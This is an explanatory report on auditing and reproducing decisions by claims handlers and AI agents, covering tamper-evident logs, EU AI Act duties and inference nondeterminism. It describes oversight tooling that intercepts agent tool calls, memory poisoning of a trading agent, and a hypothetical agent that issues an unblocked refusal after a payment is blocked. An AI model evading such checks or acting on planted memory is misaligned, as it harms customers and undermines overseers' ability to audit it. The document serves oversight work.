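# Auditing, reproducing and assigning responsibility for decisions made by people and by AI systems

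## What it takes to hold a decision-maker to account

In its simplest sense, accountability means that whoever makes a decision must later explain it to someone who can judge the explanation and act on that judgement. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) traces one root of the practice to ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and could face a jury if they lost its confidence. Another root is the auditing of estates, where a steward had to show that the accounts were true.

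For most of that history the decision-makers were people, alone or in organisations. Organisations now also hand decisions to AI systems. A decision here is any choice that changes someone's position, such as refusing a claim, granting a loan or making a payment. When a decision does harm, the people affected want to know what happened, whether it would happen again, why, and who answers for it, whether a person or an AI system decided. How well they can answer these questions depends a good deal on which of the two it was, and neither is always easier to hold to account.

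### One claim, refused twice

Suppose a traveller catches pneumonia in Spain, spends four nights in hospital and claims the £4,200 bill on her travel insurance. The policy excludes illness arising from any pre-existing medical condition that the insurer has not agreed to cover, and it counts any respiratory condition treated in the last five years as pre-existing. Her medical records show a single inhaler, prescribed three years earlier for a persistent cough. It is a matter of judgement whether the cough was a "respiratory condition" and whether it had anything to do with the pneumonia.

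In one version, a claims handler opens the file, reads the hospital report, looks up the exclusion, perhaps consults the insurer's medical team, and sends a letter refusing the claim. In the other, an AI agent reads the same file, looks up the policy terms in a database and sends the letter without an employee checking it first. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The two letters are identical, so the customer cannot tell whether hers came from the claims handler or the AI agent.

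In the UK, *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* put the acceptance rate for travel claims at 83–86%, with complaints at 5–6% of claims. A customer who can't resolve a complaint with the insurer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Fox (2026) reported in *FOS issues travel insurance warning as complaints rise ahead of holiday season* that the service received 3,200 travel insurance complaints between April and December 2025, and that declined claims were among the most common grounds.

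The AI version goes somewhat further than what insurers say they do today. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven cooperating agents that have handled Australian claims for spoiled food, up to 500 Australian dollars, since July 2025. The agents check cover, weather and signs of fraud and calculate a payment, but a person makes the final decision. Allianz is exploring the same approach for travel delays. Its travel arm, Allianz Partners, told the trade journal ITIJ that AI sorts claims into those ready to pay and those that need further handling, which suggests that approvals are easier to automate than refusals. Having an agent refuse a contested medical claim by itself is harder, but may not be far off. In a GlobalData poll reported in Actuarial Post's *Travel insurance will automate first* (2026), nearly half of the insurance professionals thought travel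 was the line of insurance most ready for end-to-end automation. The report gives no sample size, so the figure is at best a rough indication of opinion in the industry.

### How the agent gets from the file to the letter

The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that predicts text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "We are unable to", it might give "accept" a probability of 50%, "pay" 20% and unrelated words almost none. Software picks one token, usually at random weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A one-page letter takes several hundred rounds. The probabilities depend on the text and on numbers in the model called weights, which are set during training and, in an ordinary deployment, stay the same from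 one claim to the next. The model also has no memory of earlier claims unless the surrounding software supplies one.

The prompt is everything the model is given before it starts to produce text. Here it would include the insurer's standing instructions ("You assess medical claims under the following rules...") and the customer's claim file. A small change in the prompt can change the probabilities, and therefore the outcome.

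A model acts through tool calls. It produces a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and the details the tool needs, such as the policy database and the customer's policy number. Ordinary software recognises the format, runs the query and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. In the refused claim, the model might first request the exclusions, then produce some working text about whether the inhaler counts, then the letter, and finally a request to the email system, which sends it. *No One to Blame* (2026) contrasts such agents with older AI systems that carried out one strictly defined task. An insurer might have used one of those to score claims for fraud and left everything else to its staff.

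Several parties are involved with the agent. The provider builds or supplies the AI system. There may be more than one provider, since one company often trains the language model and another builds the claims software around it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the insurer. The user is the person who operates it, say an employee who assigns it the morning's claims. The customer who receives the letter has none of these roles, although the decision is about her. She has no contract with the provider and has never seen the prompt.

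### What different people would ask

The insurer's own auditor may also review the file on the refusal, and so may a court if the customer's dispute ends up there.

| | The customer | The insurer's auditor | A court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | What did you read about me, and which term did you use? | Does the file show each step, with dates? | What can each side prove about how the insurer reached the refusal? |
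| Would it happen again? | If I send the claim in again, do I get the same answer? | How many other claims went the same way? | Was this a slip or a practice? |
| Why? | Why does one inhaler count? | Did the reason in the letter drive the refusal, or did something else? | Does the evidence link the cough to the pneumonia? |
| Was it valid? | Do I have to accept this? | Did whoever sent the letter have authority to refuse £4,200? | Did the contract permit the refusal, and does the letter bind the insurer? |
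| Who answers? | Whom do I complain to, and who can pay me? | Which team has to fix it? | Who is liable? |

People use the same words for different needs. The customer wants one bill paid. The auditor cares less about that bill than about whether four hundred others went wrong in the same way. A court has to decide between two parties even when the evidence is thin, so the outcome can depend heavily on who must prove what. The ombudsman works under a similar constraint, and the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5780053*, a decision on a cancelled trip, sets out how it divides the burden of proof: the customer must show that the policy covers the event in principle, and an insurer that relies on an exclusion must then show that the exclusion applies. In the pneumonia case, the insurer would therefore have to prove that the customer's cough was relevant.

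### The actor and the forum

Scholars use "accountability" loosely. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Much recent work on AI, however, starts from one definition, given in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. For Bovens, accountability links two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor owes the forum an account of what it did, with reasons. The forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and consequences for the actor may follow.

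The relation usually has three stages. In the refused claim, the insurer, as actor, first tells the ombudsman, as forum, what it did and on what grounds. The ombudsman then asks where the medical evidence is and whether anyone qualified looked at it. Finally, the ombudsman upholds or rejects the complaint. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes explicit the standards by which the forum judges, which Bovens leaves in the background. These standards differ between forums. A court applies the contract and the law, an ombudsman asks what is fair and reasonable, and a professional body might ask whether a doctor on the insurer's medical team met the standards of the profession. The same conduct may therefore satisfy one forum and fail another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

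Openness alone does not meet the definition of accountability. UK insurers' acceptance rates are public, so a researcher can compare firms. But when an insurer refuses a customer, having published its rate does not oblige it to explain that refusal to anyone who can do something about it.

Scholars disagree about how much "consequences" should include. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens also insists that sanctions must be possible, because this separates being held to account from volunteering information, but he prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without the power to formally punish anyone. "Consequences" also suits a refused insurance claim better, since the customer mostly wants the decision corrected and a fine on the insurer would not pay her hospital bill. Cranefield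 and Oren list four remedies from the literature on public services: correcting the error, compensating for the harm, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. The guarantee differs most between a human claims handler and an AI agent. An insurer can retrain the handler and hope the error does not recur, whereas it can change the agent's prompt overnight for every future claim, for better or worse.

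Bovens allows the actor to be an individual or an organisation, which leaves open who the actor is when an AI agent sends the letter. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system lacks the legal personhood to be a real actor, and proposes treating it as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons auditors can examine without supposing that the system itself is to blame. Cranefield and Oren go further and ask what a software agent would need in order to give accounts, demand them from others and learn from the exchange. An agent can take some part in the first two stages of accountability, since it can supply information and answer questions. The third stage, facing consequences, is harder. A forum can order changes to an agent, but a fine or dismissal would not penalise it because it has no money or job of its own to lose.

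The insurer owes the customer fair handling whether a human handler or an AI agent decides the claim, so replacing the handler changes accountability inside the firm more than accountability to the customer. Within the firm, the handler is an actor who answers to a manager, the forum, and can lose their job. That relation disappears when an agent replaces the handler. The people who chose, configured or supplied the agent remain, but none of them looked at this claim. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap if the harm seems to call for blame and no person meets the usual conditions for being blamed.

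Being answerable for a decision is less serious than being to blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person in charge of an agent must first answer for what happened, and becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. A claims director who never saw the file can still owe the customer an explanation.

### Accountable, auditable, audited

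Accountability works poorly if nobody can establish the facts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal. Auditability is the property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check a decision and trace who was behind it. Auditing is the work of checking and tracing. An insurer can therefore have an auditable agent that no one audits, or send auditors into a department whose records are useless. The paper breaks auditability into five conditions, including recoverable actions and records that nobody can alter undetected, and concludes that no agent system can be accountable without it.

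A real insurance refusal complicates that conclusion. *DRN-3440425*, a 2022 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, concerns Mr K, who developed pneumonia on holiday. His insurer refused to pay because it linked the illness to a lung disease he had not declared. The insurer never sent the ombudsman its file, so the ombudsman could not tell which policy term it had relied on or what its clinical team had contributed. The ombudsman had to look up the current terms online and assume that the old ones were similar. Mr K still won, because the insurer had to show that the exclusion applied and had not done so.

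So a forum can impose consequences without an evidence trail (the records from which someone can later reconstruct a decision), provided the rules make the party that should have kept the records bear the loss. Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. In that sense they are right about Mr K's case, because the ombudsman knew the reason the insurer had given Mr K but could not check it against the exact policy term or any medical evidence. An investigator had at first recommended that the insurer pay the claim with interest, but the final decision only directed it to assess the claim again. The decision does not mention AI, and the missing record was an ordinary claims file.

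### Three things called reproducibility

People who ask whether a decision is "reproducible" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

People holding a decision-maker to account may want to reconstruct the decision from records. American insurance regulators have long asked for this. The NAIC's *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997), a template for US states from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, requires each claim file to hold enough detail to reconstruct what the insurer did, with a date on every relevant document. An insurer that denies a claim under a particular provision must also cite that provision in writing. The ombudsman would have needed only a few minutes with such a file to find which term Mr K's insurer had used.

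They may instead want a rerun, in which the same decision-maker is given the same case again under stated conditions and the results are compared. The handler who refused the pneumonia claim may remember it, may know about the complaint, or may have left the firm. The agent will not remember the claim unless its software has stored it. But rerunning the agent is of little use unless the insurer can supply the same model, the same prompt and the policy database as it was on the day of the decision.

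They may also want to know whether the insurer decides like cases alike. Another traveller with the same cough, the same inhaler and the same pneumonia might be assigned to a different handler, or might send the agent a hospital report that is worded differently. Consistency is how often equivalent cases receive the same decision, and it can't be judged from a single file. Kun describes the classic test for it, the audit study, in which researchers send pairs of testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord and compare how they are treated. Researchers have since applied this design to algorithms.

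An insurer might have a complete file on a refused claim but be unable to rerun the decision because the handler has retired. An AI agent might refuse the same claim in all of a hundred runs, yet pay an otherwise identical claim in which the doctor wrote "puffer" instead of "inhaler". A firm that refuses everyone with an inhaler on record is consistent but may be wrong about most of them. In practice, reconstruction has to come first, because nobody can rerun a case or find a similar one without knowing what went into the original.

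## What records a decision leaves

Anyone reconstructing the decision to refuse the pneumonia claim has to rely on the records it left. If a claims handler refused the claim, there is a file, and if an AI agent did, there should be a log that software wrote automatically while the agent worked.

### The handler's file and the agent's log

The handler's file would probably hold the claim form, the hospital report, the customer's medical records, dated notes, emails with the medical team, and a copy of the letter with the handler's name at the bottom. If a panel discussed the claim, there might be minutes. Very little of this shows the handler's thinking. A note such as "inhaler 3 yrs ago, exclusion applies" could follow twenty minutes of hesitation or none, and the file would not show which pages of the medical records the handler skipped. An auditor can fill some of the gaps by asking the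 handler, at least while the handler still works there and remembers the claim.

An agent produces text at every step, and software can copy all of it. A full log of the refusal would include the claim file as the agent received it, the prompt, the model version and its settings, every tool call with its result, any approval by an employee, the working text and the final letter, each with a timestamp. It would show that a particular page of the medical records was in the prompt, which is more than anyone can establish about a human reader, but not how that page affected the decision. The working text may not describe what produced the refusal, even if it reads like an explanation.

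These records exist only if the agent's developer writes the logging code and the insurer configures it for claims work. Engineers often keep logs mainly to find bugs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a proposed audit system for groups of software agents and robots, point out that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, the order of the entries, or whether any are missing. Engineers can tolerate these gaps, but the parties to a dispute over money will contest them.

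Firms that trade securities already keep stricter records. Their audit trails show who placed each order, what they ordered, and when. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on AI trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when an agent places the order, the trail still records the order but no longer shows the reason for it. They are comparing agents with conventional trading algorithms, whose logic an auditor can read in the code. The loss is smaller compared with a human trader, because the trail never contained the trader's reasons either.

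### Five conditions, applied to the refusal

Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions for auditability from the verdict an auditor would want to reach, which covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own condition, and a system can meet four and still fail the fifth.

Action recoverability requires a usable record of every action that matters. Suppose four actions mattered on the pneumonia claim: the agent retrieved the policy terms, the medical records and the hospital report, and sent the letter. If all four appear in the log, coverage is 4/4, or 100%. If an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each action (the tool, the request, the result, the time and the account it ran under) but the log keeps only the tool and the time, the fidelity of the record is 2/5, or 40%.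 The auditor can see that the agent looked up the policy, but not which exclusion the lookup returned. A handler's note that reads "spoke to medical team" similarly omits what the team said.

Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around the action, such as retries, blocked attempts and approvals. The agent might first have tried to pay the £4,200, been blocked by a rule against payments over £1,000 without a medical review, and then issued a refusal, which no rule blocked. If the log contains only the final letter, the auditor sees an ordinary refusal under an exclusion and has no reason to suspect that a payment was blocked. A missing approval is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody approved the refusal or that the software did not record approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but they have not solved the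 problem.

A small omission can do the most damage to policy checkability, the ability to tell from the record whether the agent followed a rule. Suppose the insurer requires a doctor on its medical team to review a claim before anyone refuses it for a pre-existing condition. To check a refusal against this rule, an auditor needs to know the ground of refusal, whether a doctor reviewed the claim, when the review took place and when the letter went out. Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to tell. They prove that if a field the rule requires is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the record is never enough to tell. This is because checking the rule takes all the required fields, and combining entries cannot supply a field that none of them contains.

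The authors say this is not a deep result, but it has large practical effects. If the insurer's software has no field for the time of the doctor's review, the log cannot show that any of four hundred refusals followed the rule, and logging ten times as many events of the same kind would not help. The auditor might still find the time elsewhere, for example in the medical team's emails, much as the ombudsman in Mr K's case found policy terms online. The result covers only rules that a machine can check, and no extra field would settle whether a persistent cough is a "respiratory condition". Paper forms can fail in the same way, and the American regulators guard against one version of this failure by requiring a date on every relevant document in a claim file.

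Responsibility attribution means tracing an action back to whoever started it. A handler's letter carries one name, although the head of claims may have written the template and a doctor may have supplied the reason. An agent's letter may involve an employee who assigned the claim, the agent itself, another company's add-on that the agent selected while working, and a database that the add-on queried. Logs usually record only whatever acted last. Even with a good log, it can be hard to work out what went wrong. Ren and colleagues cite Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, on which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

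### Detecting a changed record

The remaining condition, evidence integrity, supports the other four, since a complete record is of little use if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, people with access can edit entries without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. Hash chains give stronger protection, and digital signatures give the strongest.

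A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two texts that give the same string. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself together with the previous hash. A three-entry log of the refusal might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are often 64 characters long):

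| Entry | Content | Calculated from | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, agent retrieves the exclusion | Entry 1 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:15, agent retrieves medical records: one inhaler | Entry 2 and a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 09:17, agent sends the refusal | Entry 3 and 7c09 | e2b6 |

Suppose an employee later changes "one inhaler" to "four inhalers" to make the refusal look better. The altered entry's hash is now, say, 15d8, which does not match the stored 7c09. If the employee overwrites 7c09 with 15d8, entry 3 fails the check, because its hash depended on the old value. The change breaks every link after entry 2.

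But nothing in the calculation is secret, so an employee who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end in a moment, and the forged chain will pass. The chain protects the log against its keeper only if a copy of the latest hash, e2b6, exists somewhere the keeper cannot change it. The insurer might send the hash to an outside auditor every night, or print it at the foot of the refusal letter. A rewritten log would then end in a different hash from the one the auditor or the customer holds.

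The insurer can also sign the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops a forger who lacks the private key, but an insurer that holds both the log and the key can sign a forged version undetected unless someone outside has kept the earlier signature. In Du and Chen's design, the author of each message signs it, and the system regularly seals a batch of messages under a single hash linked to the previous batch. The vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold that hash, so none of them can rewrite the record alone. The design assumes that nobody steals a key and that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.

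Even a perfect chain shows only that the record has not changed since a certain point. If the software wrote "one inhaler" when the file listed two, the chain preserves the mistake, and it cannot protect a record of the blocked payment if the software never made one. Signing an old log today also cannot rule out earlier edits because, as Nian and colleagues note, the guarantee covers only the period after the signature.

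Ordinary files have a rougher form of the same protection, because different people and organisations keep copies. A handler who rewrites a note cannot also rewrite the customer's copy of a letter or the hospital's copy of its report. Notes that exist only in the insurer's claims system may have no protection. Courts have their own ways of deciding how far to trust such notes.

### What the cost and security figures measure

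Tamper-evident logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their group's program, which sits between a model and its tools. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans the contents, checks them against the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, an agent making ten tool calls on a claim would lose less than a tenth of a second, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

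An insurer would probably worry more about what this figure leaves out, such as storing the records for years, paying people to review them and waiting for someone to approve the calls that Aegis holds. The record is also incomplete by the paper's own standard, because it identifies what made each call but not the whole chain behind it.

It is harder to establish how far existing agents fall short. The researchers used Agent Audit, another of their tools, to scan the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. They reported 617 security findings, 269 of which the tool rated as critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scan did not test whether the projects kept usable records. Nian and colleagues argue, reasonably, that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, but a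 secure agent may also keep no log.

The total of 617 findings is not a count of confirmed faults. Only 134 of them fell in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, though the rate for the six projects may be quite different. The researchers did not examine commercial agents, and they have not yet audited one deployed system against all five conditions from start to finish.

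They also tested what an auditor can recover without the logs, which can easily be lost when someone copies an agent's output into an email or a report. In their method, each agent in a team leaves a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. The method assigned 82–87% of the text to the correct agent in ordinary conditions. After the researchers stripped out every identifier, it assigned 22–24% correctly, compared with 0–4% for the other methods they tested. It might help show which agent wrote a paragraph of the refusal letter, but it could not recover the query that the agent sent to the policy database.

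### What studies of trading agents record

The survey by Ren and colleagues lists ten signals that a reviewer of a decision would want, from the one that studies record most often to the one they record least. The table applies these signals to the pneumonia claim in the same order.

| Signal | In the agent's log | In the handler's file |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Working text, any stated confidence | A brief note, if anything |
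| Time-stamped inputs | Claim file and policy terms, with source and time | Dated documents, but no trace of which pages the handler read |
| Model version and configuration | Model, prompt and settings in force that day | The handler's name and the guidance in force |
| Messages between agents | Handover from a document-reading agent to a deciding one | Emails, but rarely conversations |
| Evaluation over time | How often the agent's refusals fell on complaint | The same figure for the handler, if the firm keeps it |
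| State and memory | Stored notes that the agent drew on, and when it wrote them | Nothing |
| Order linked to intent | The refusal, tied to the exclusion and to the authority to refuse | The exclusion cited in the letter, and the handler's authority limit |
| Human intervention | Who approved or changed the refusal, and why | A manager's sign-off |
| External records | The hospital's own copy of its report | The same |
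| Identical-input replay | The result of running the claim again | Hard to obtain from someone who may remember the claim |

Ren and colleagues also rank evidence by how much it depends on the agent. They rank the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence lowest, comparing these to the assurances that a company's managers give its auditor. Internal records such as tool-call logs come next, followed by tests that rerun the decision, inspection of the model's internal workings, and finally confirmation from outside. They illustrate the difference with a fictional trade in which the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. They count any record the agent can rewrite afterwards as self-report, however detailed it is.

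By this ranking, the signal that studies record most often is the weakest evidence. Ren and colleagues checked which studies recorded the five things needed to reconstruct one decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None recorded more than three. Alpha Arena, for example, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the links to orders, but not the model version and configuration or any human intervention.

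This finding covers only published research, most of which tests whether agents can trade well. The survey did not examine banks' logs, which may be much better than those academics keep. The coding is also provisional, partly because Ren and colleagues could read some of the studies only in summary. Still, only two of the studies addressed audit, incident review or supervisory examination, so a bank would find little published work on how to reconstruct an agent's decision.

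An agent's memory is a particular weakness. In one experiment in the survey, false information planted in a trading agent's memory persisted across sessions. If the insurer's software let the claims agent store a note that inhalers always indicate asthma, the note could affect hundreds of later refusals. To find those refusals, an investigator would need a record of which decisions used the note, and none of the agent designs in the survey keeps such a record.

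### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the provision on the law firm Mishcon's site, lists three purposes for the logs. They must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or undergoes a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor how it operates. These purposes concern supervision of the system as a whole and do not include reconstructing one decision for the person it affected, although a good log would serve both uses.

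Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article specifies no fields for other high-risk systems, so a provider could keep extensive logs that omit the one field needed to apply a particular rule. It also does not require hash chains or any other protection against alteration.

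Mishcon's *Article 19* reproduces the provider's duty to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A provider that is a bank or other financial institution keeps these logs with the records it must hold under financial services law. Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's draft compliance notes, also puts the deployer's minimum at six months. The insurer might therefore have lawfully deleted the log if a customer first disputes a refusal in the seventh month.

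These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on firms to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Du and Chen prematurely describe the logging obligation as already in force.

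Even in 2028 the Act may not apply to the pneumonia claim. The insurer and its customer are in the UK, and for private insurance Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover but doesn't mention travel claims. Ren and colleagues see a similar gap for trading agents, since Annex III doesn't list algorithmic trading. American broker-dealers already face a stricter rule on altered records. They must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate any record someone changes or deletes. But that rule was written for a firm's books, and it doesn't settle whether an agent's prompts and working text count as records.

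### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A log of the refusal would contain the customer's medical history. A handler reads the history and writes one line about the inhaler, but the agent's software puts the history into the prompt. If the log keeps the full prompt for every step, it keeps another copy each time. Such a log is worth stealing, so the insurer has to secure it as carefully as the medical records themselves.

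The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 19 of the AI Act applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, reads these rules cautiously and recommends logging only what the three purposes in Article 12 require and replacing identifying details with codes where possible. But nobody knows in advance which field will matter in a dispute, and the person most likely to need the log is the one whose data the law protects. If the insurer left the medical records out of the log to protect the customer's privacy, she might later be unable to show that the agent had misread them.

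Hash chains make deletion harder, since removing entry 2 breaks the chain. The insurer can instead store the medical records separately and put only their hash in the log, so that deleting the records leaves the chain intact. The software should add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the records. Otherwise someone could guess a short text, such as a diagnosis, and confirm the guess by hashing it. After the deletion, the log shows only that the agent retrieved some document at 09:15, and the record of the inhaler is gone. Nian and colleagues mention such techniques, along with redaction and restricted access, but concede that they have not established which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

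### Logs that the provider holds

An insurer that rents its agent as an online service may not hold the log. The company that trained the language model may have the record of which version ran, the company that built the claims software may have the prompts and tool calls, and the insurer may have only its policy database and the letter. The AI Act's retention duties cover only the logs under each party's control, so a deployer whose provider shares nothing may have no logs to keep. Nian and colleagues list as an open research problem how to combine such partial records into one verdict without any party holding all of them.

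Ren and colleagues cite a February 2026 briefing in which ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, holds trading firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from third parties. Such a firm needs a contract that gives it access to the logs, sets how long the provider keeps them and requires notice before the model changes. It has much less bargaining power if it asks for these terms after a customer has complained.

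If the insurer runs the claims software on its own systems and rents only the language model, it can keep a good record without the provider's help, because every prompt and response passes through those systems. It can store both, with times, and file their hashes with its auditor. But it cannot verify which model produced a response, because the version name in its log comes from the provider. Providers update the models they host, and Ren and colleagues warn that the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running.

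## Whether an AI decision can be run again

Suppose the customer complains, and the insurer gives her claim to the AI agent again. The agent might write the same letter word for word, refuse the claim for a different reason, or agree to pay the £4,200. The insurer has to do more than resend the same prompt to learn anything from the result.

### Random choice

The software usually draws each token at random by design, and this is the most common cause of a different answer. For example, "We are unable to" may continue with "accept" in one run and "pay" in another. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

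Even random draws can be repeated. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that once the seed is fixed, the model, the prompt, the seed and the way the computer does its arithmetic fully determine the text. An insurer can log the first three, but the arithmetic is harder to control.

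### Rounding, and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with 0.1 and 1e20, a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

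In the first line, the exact sum in brackets has 22 digits. The usual number format keeps about 16, so the computer drops the 0.1 and stores 1e20, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token, often in a low-precision number format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the common 16-bit format BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. Because of this kind of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order slightly changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

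The order of addition changes with how many requests other users are sending. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, on a chip with many cores that work in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits one sum between several cores and then adds their partial results. With the three numbers above, a single core adding from left to right gets 0. If one core takes the 0.1 and another takes the two large numbers, the total is 0.1. The refusal letter could therefore depend on how busy the server was at 09:17, although no information from other users' requests enters the customer's claim.

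Thinking Machines Lab found that another explanation engineers often give, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, rarely applies when a model produces text. The company ran one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip and got identical results every time. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an exception on one type of Nvidia system, where a rerun matched exactly at only 30% of positions because one routine in a standard software library was unstable. Switching that routine off made every rerun identical without reducing speed.

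A tiny shift in probability changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On different hardware, the same model and prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts in four models and found them significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. In the refused claim, rounding would not overturn a lead of 50% to 20%. But an agent may produce thousands of tokens of working text before the letter, and one near-tie is enough to change what follows, because every later token depends on the ones before it.

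### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

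The company then replaced the routines that add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so this experiment doesn't show that rounding changes anything important, but other tests do. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about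 9 percentage points. When they repeated the test in a 32-bit format, the variation on those problems disappeared, but that format uses twice the memory for each number.

If an insurer's agent behaved like the model in the load test, about ten of four hundred refusals might have been decided differently at a quieter time of day. Nobody has run that test on insurance claims, so the rate could be much higher or lower.

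### Who offers exact repetition

Xin and colleagues write the output of a model as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model, D the deployment (the chips and the serving software), T a set of fixed choices about which calculation routines to use, and B everything about the batch. They call a request batch-invariant if y stays the same for every possible B. A firm with a batch-invariant system can rerun a decision by keeping the first five items, all of which it can record. No firm could recreate B, which would mean reproducing the server's traffic at the moment of the decision.

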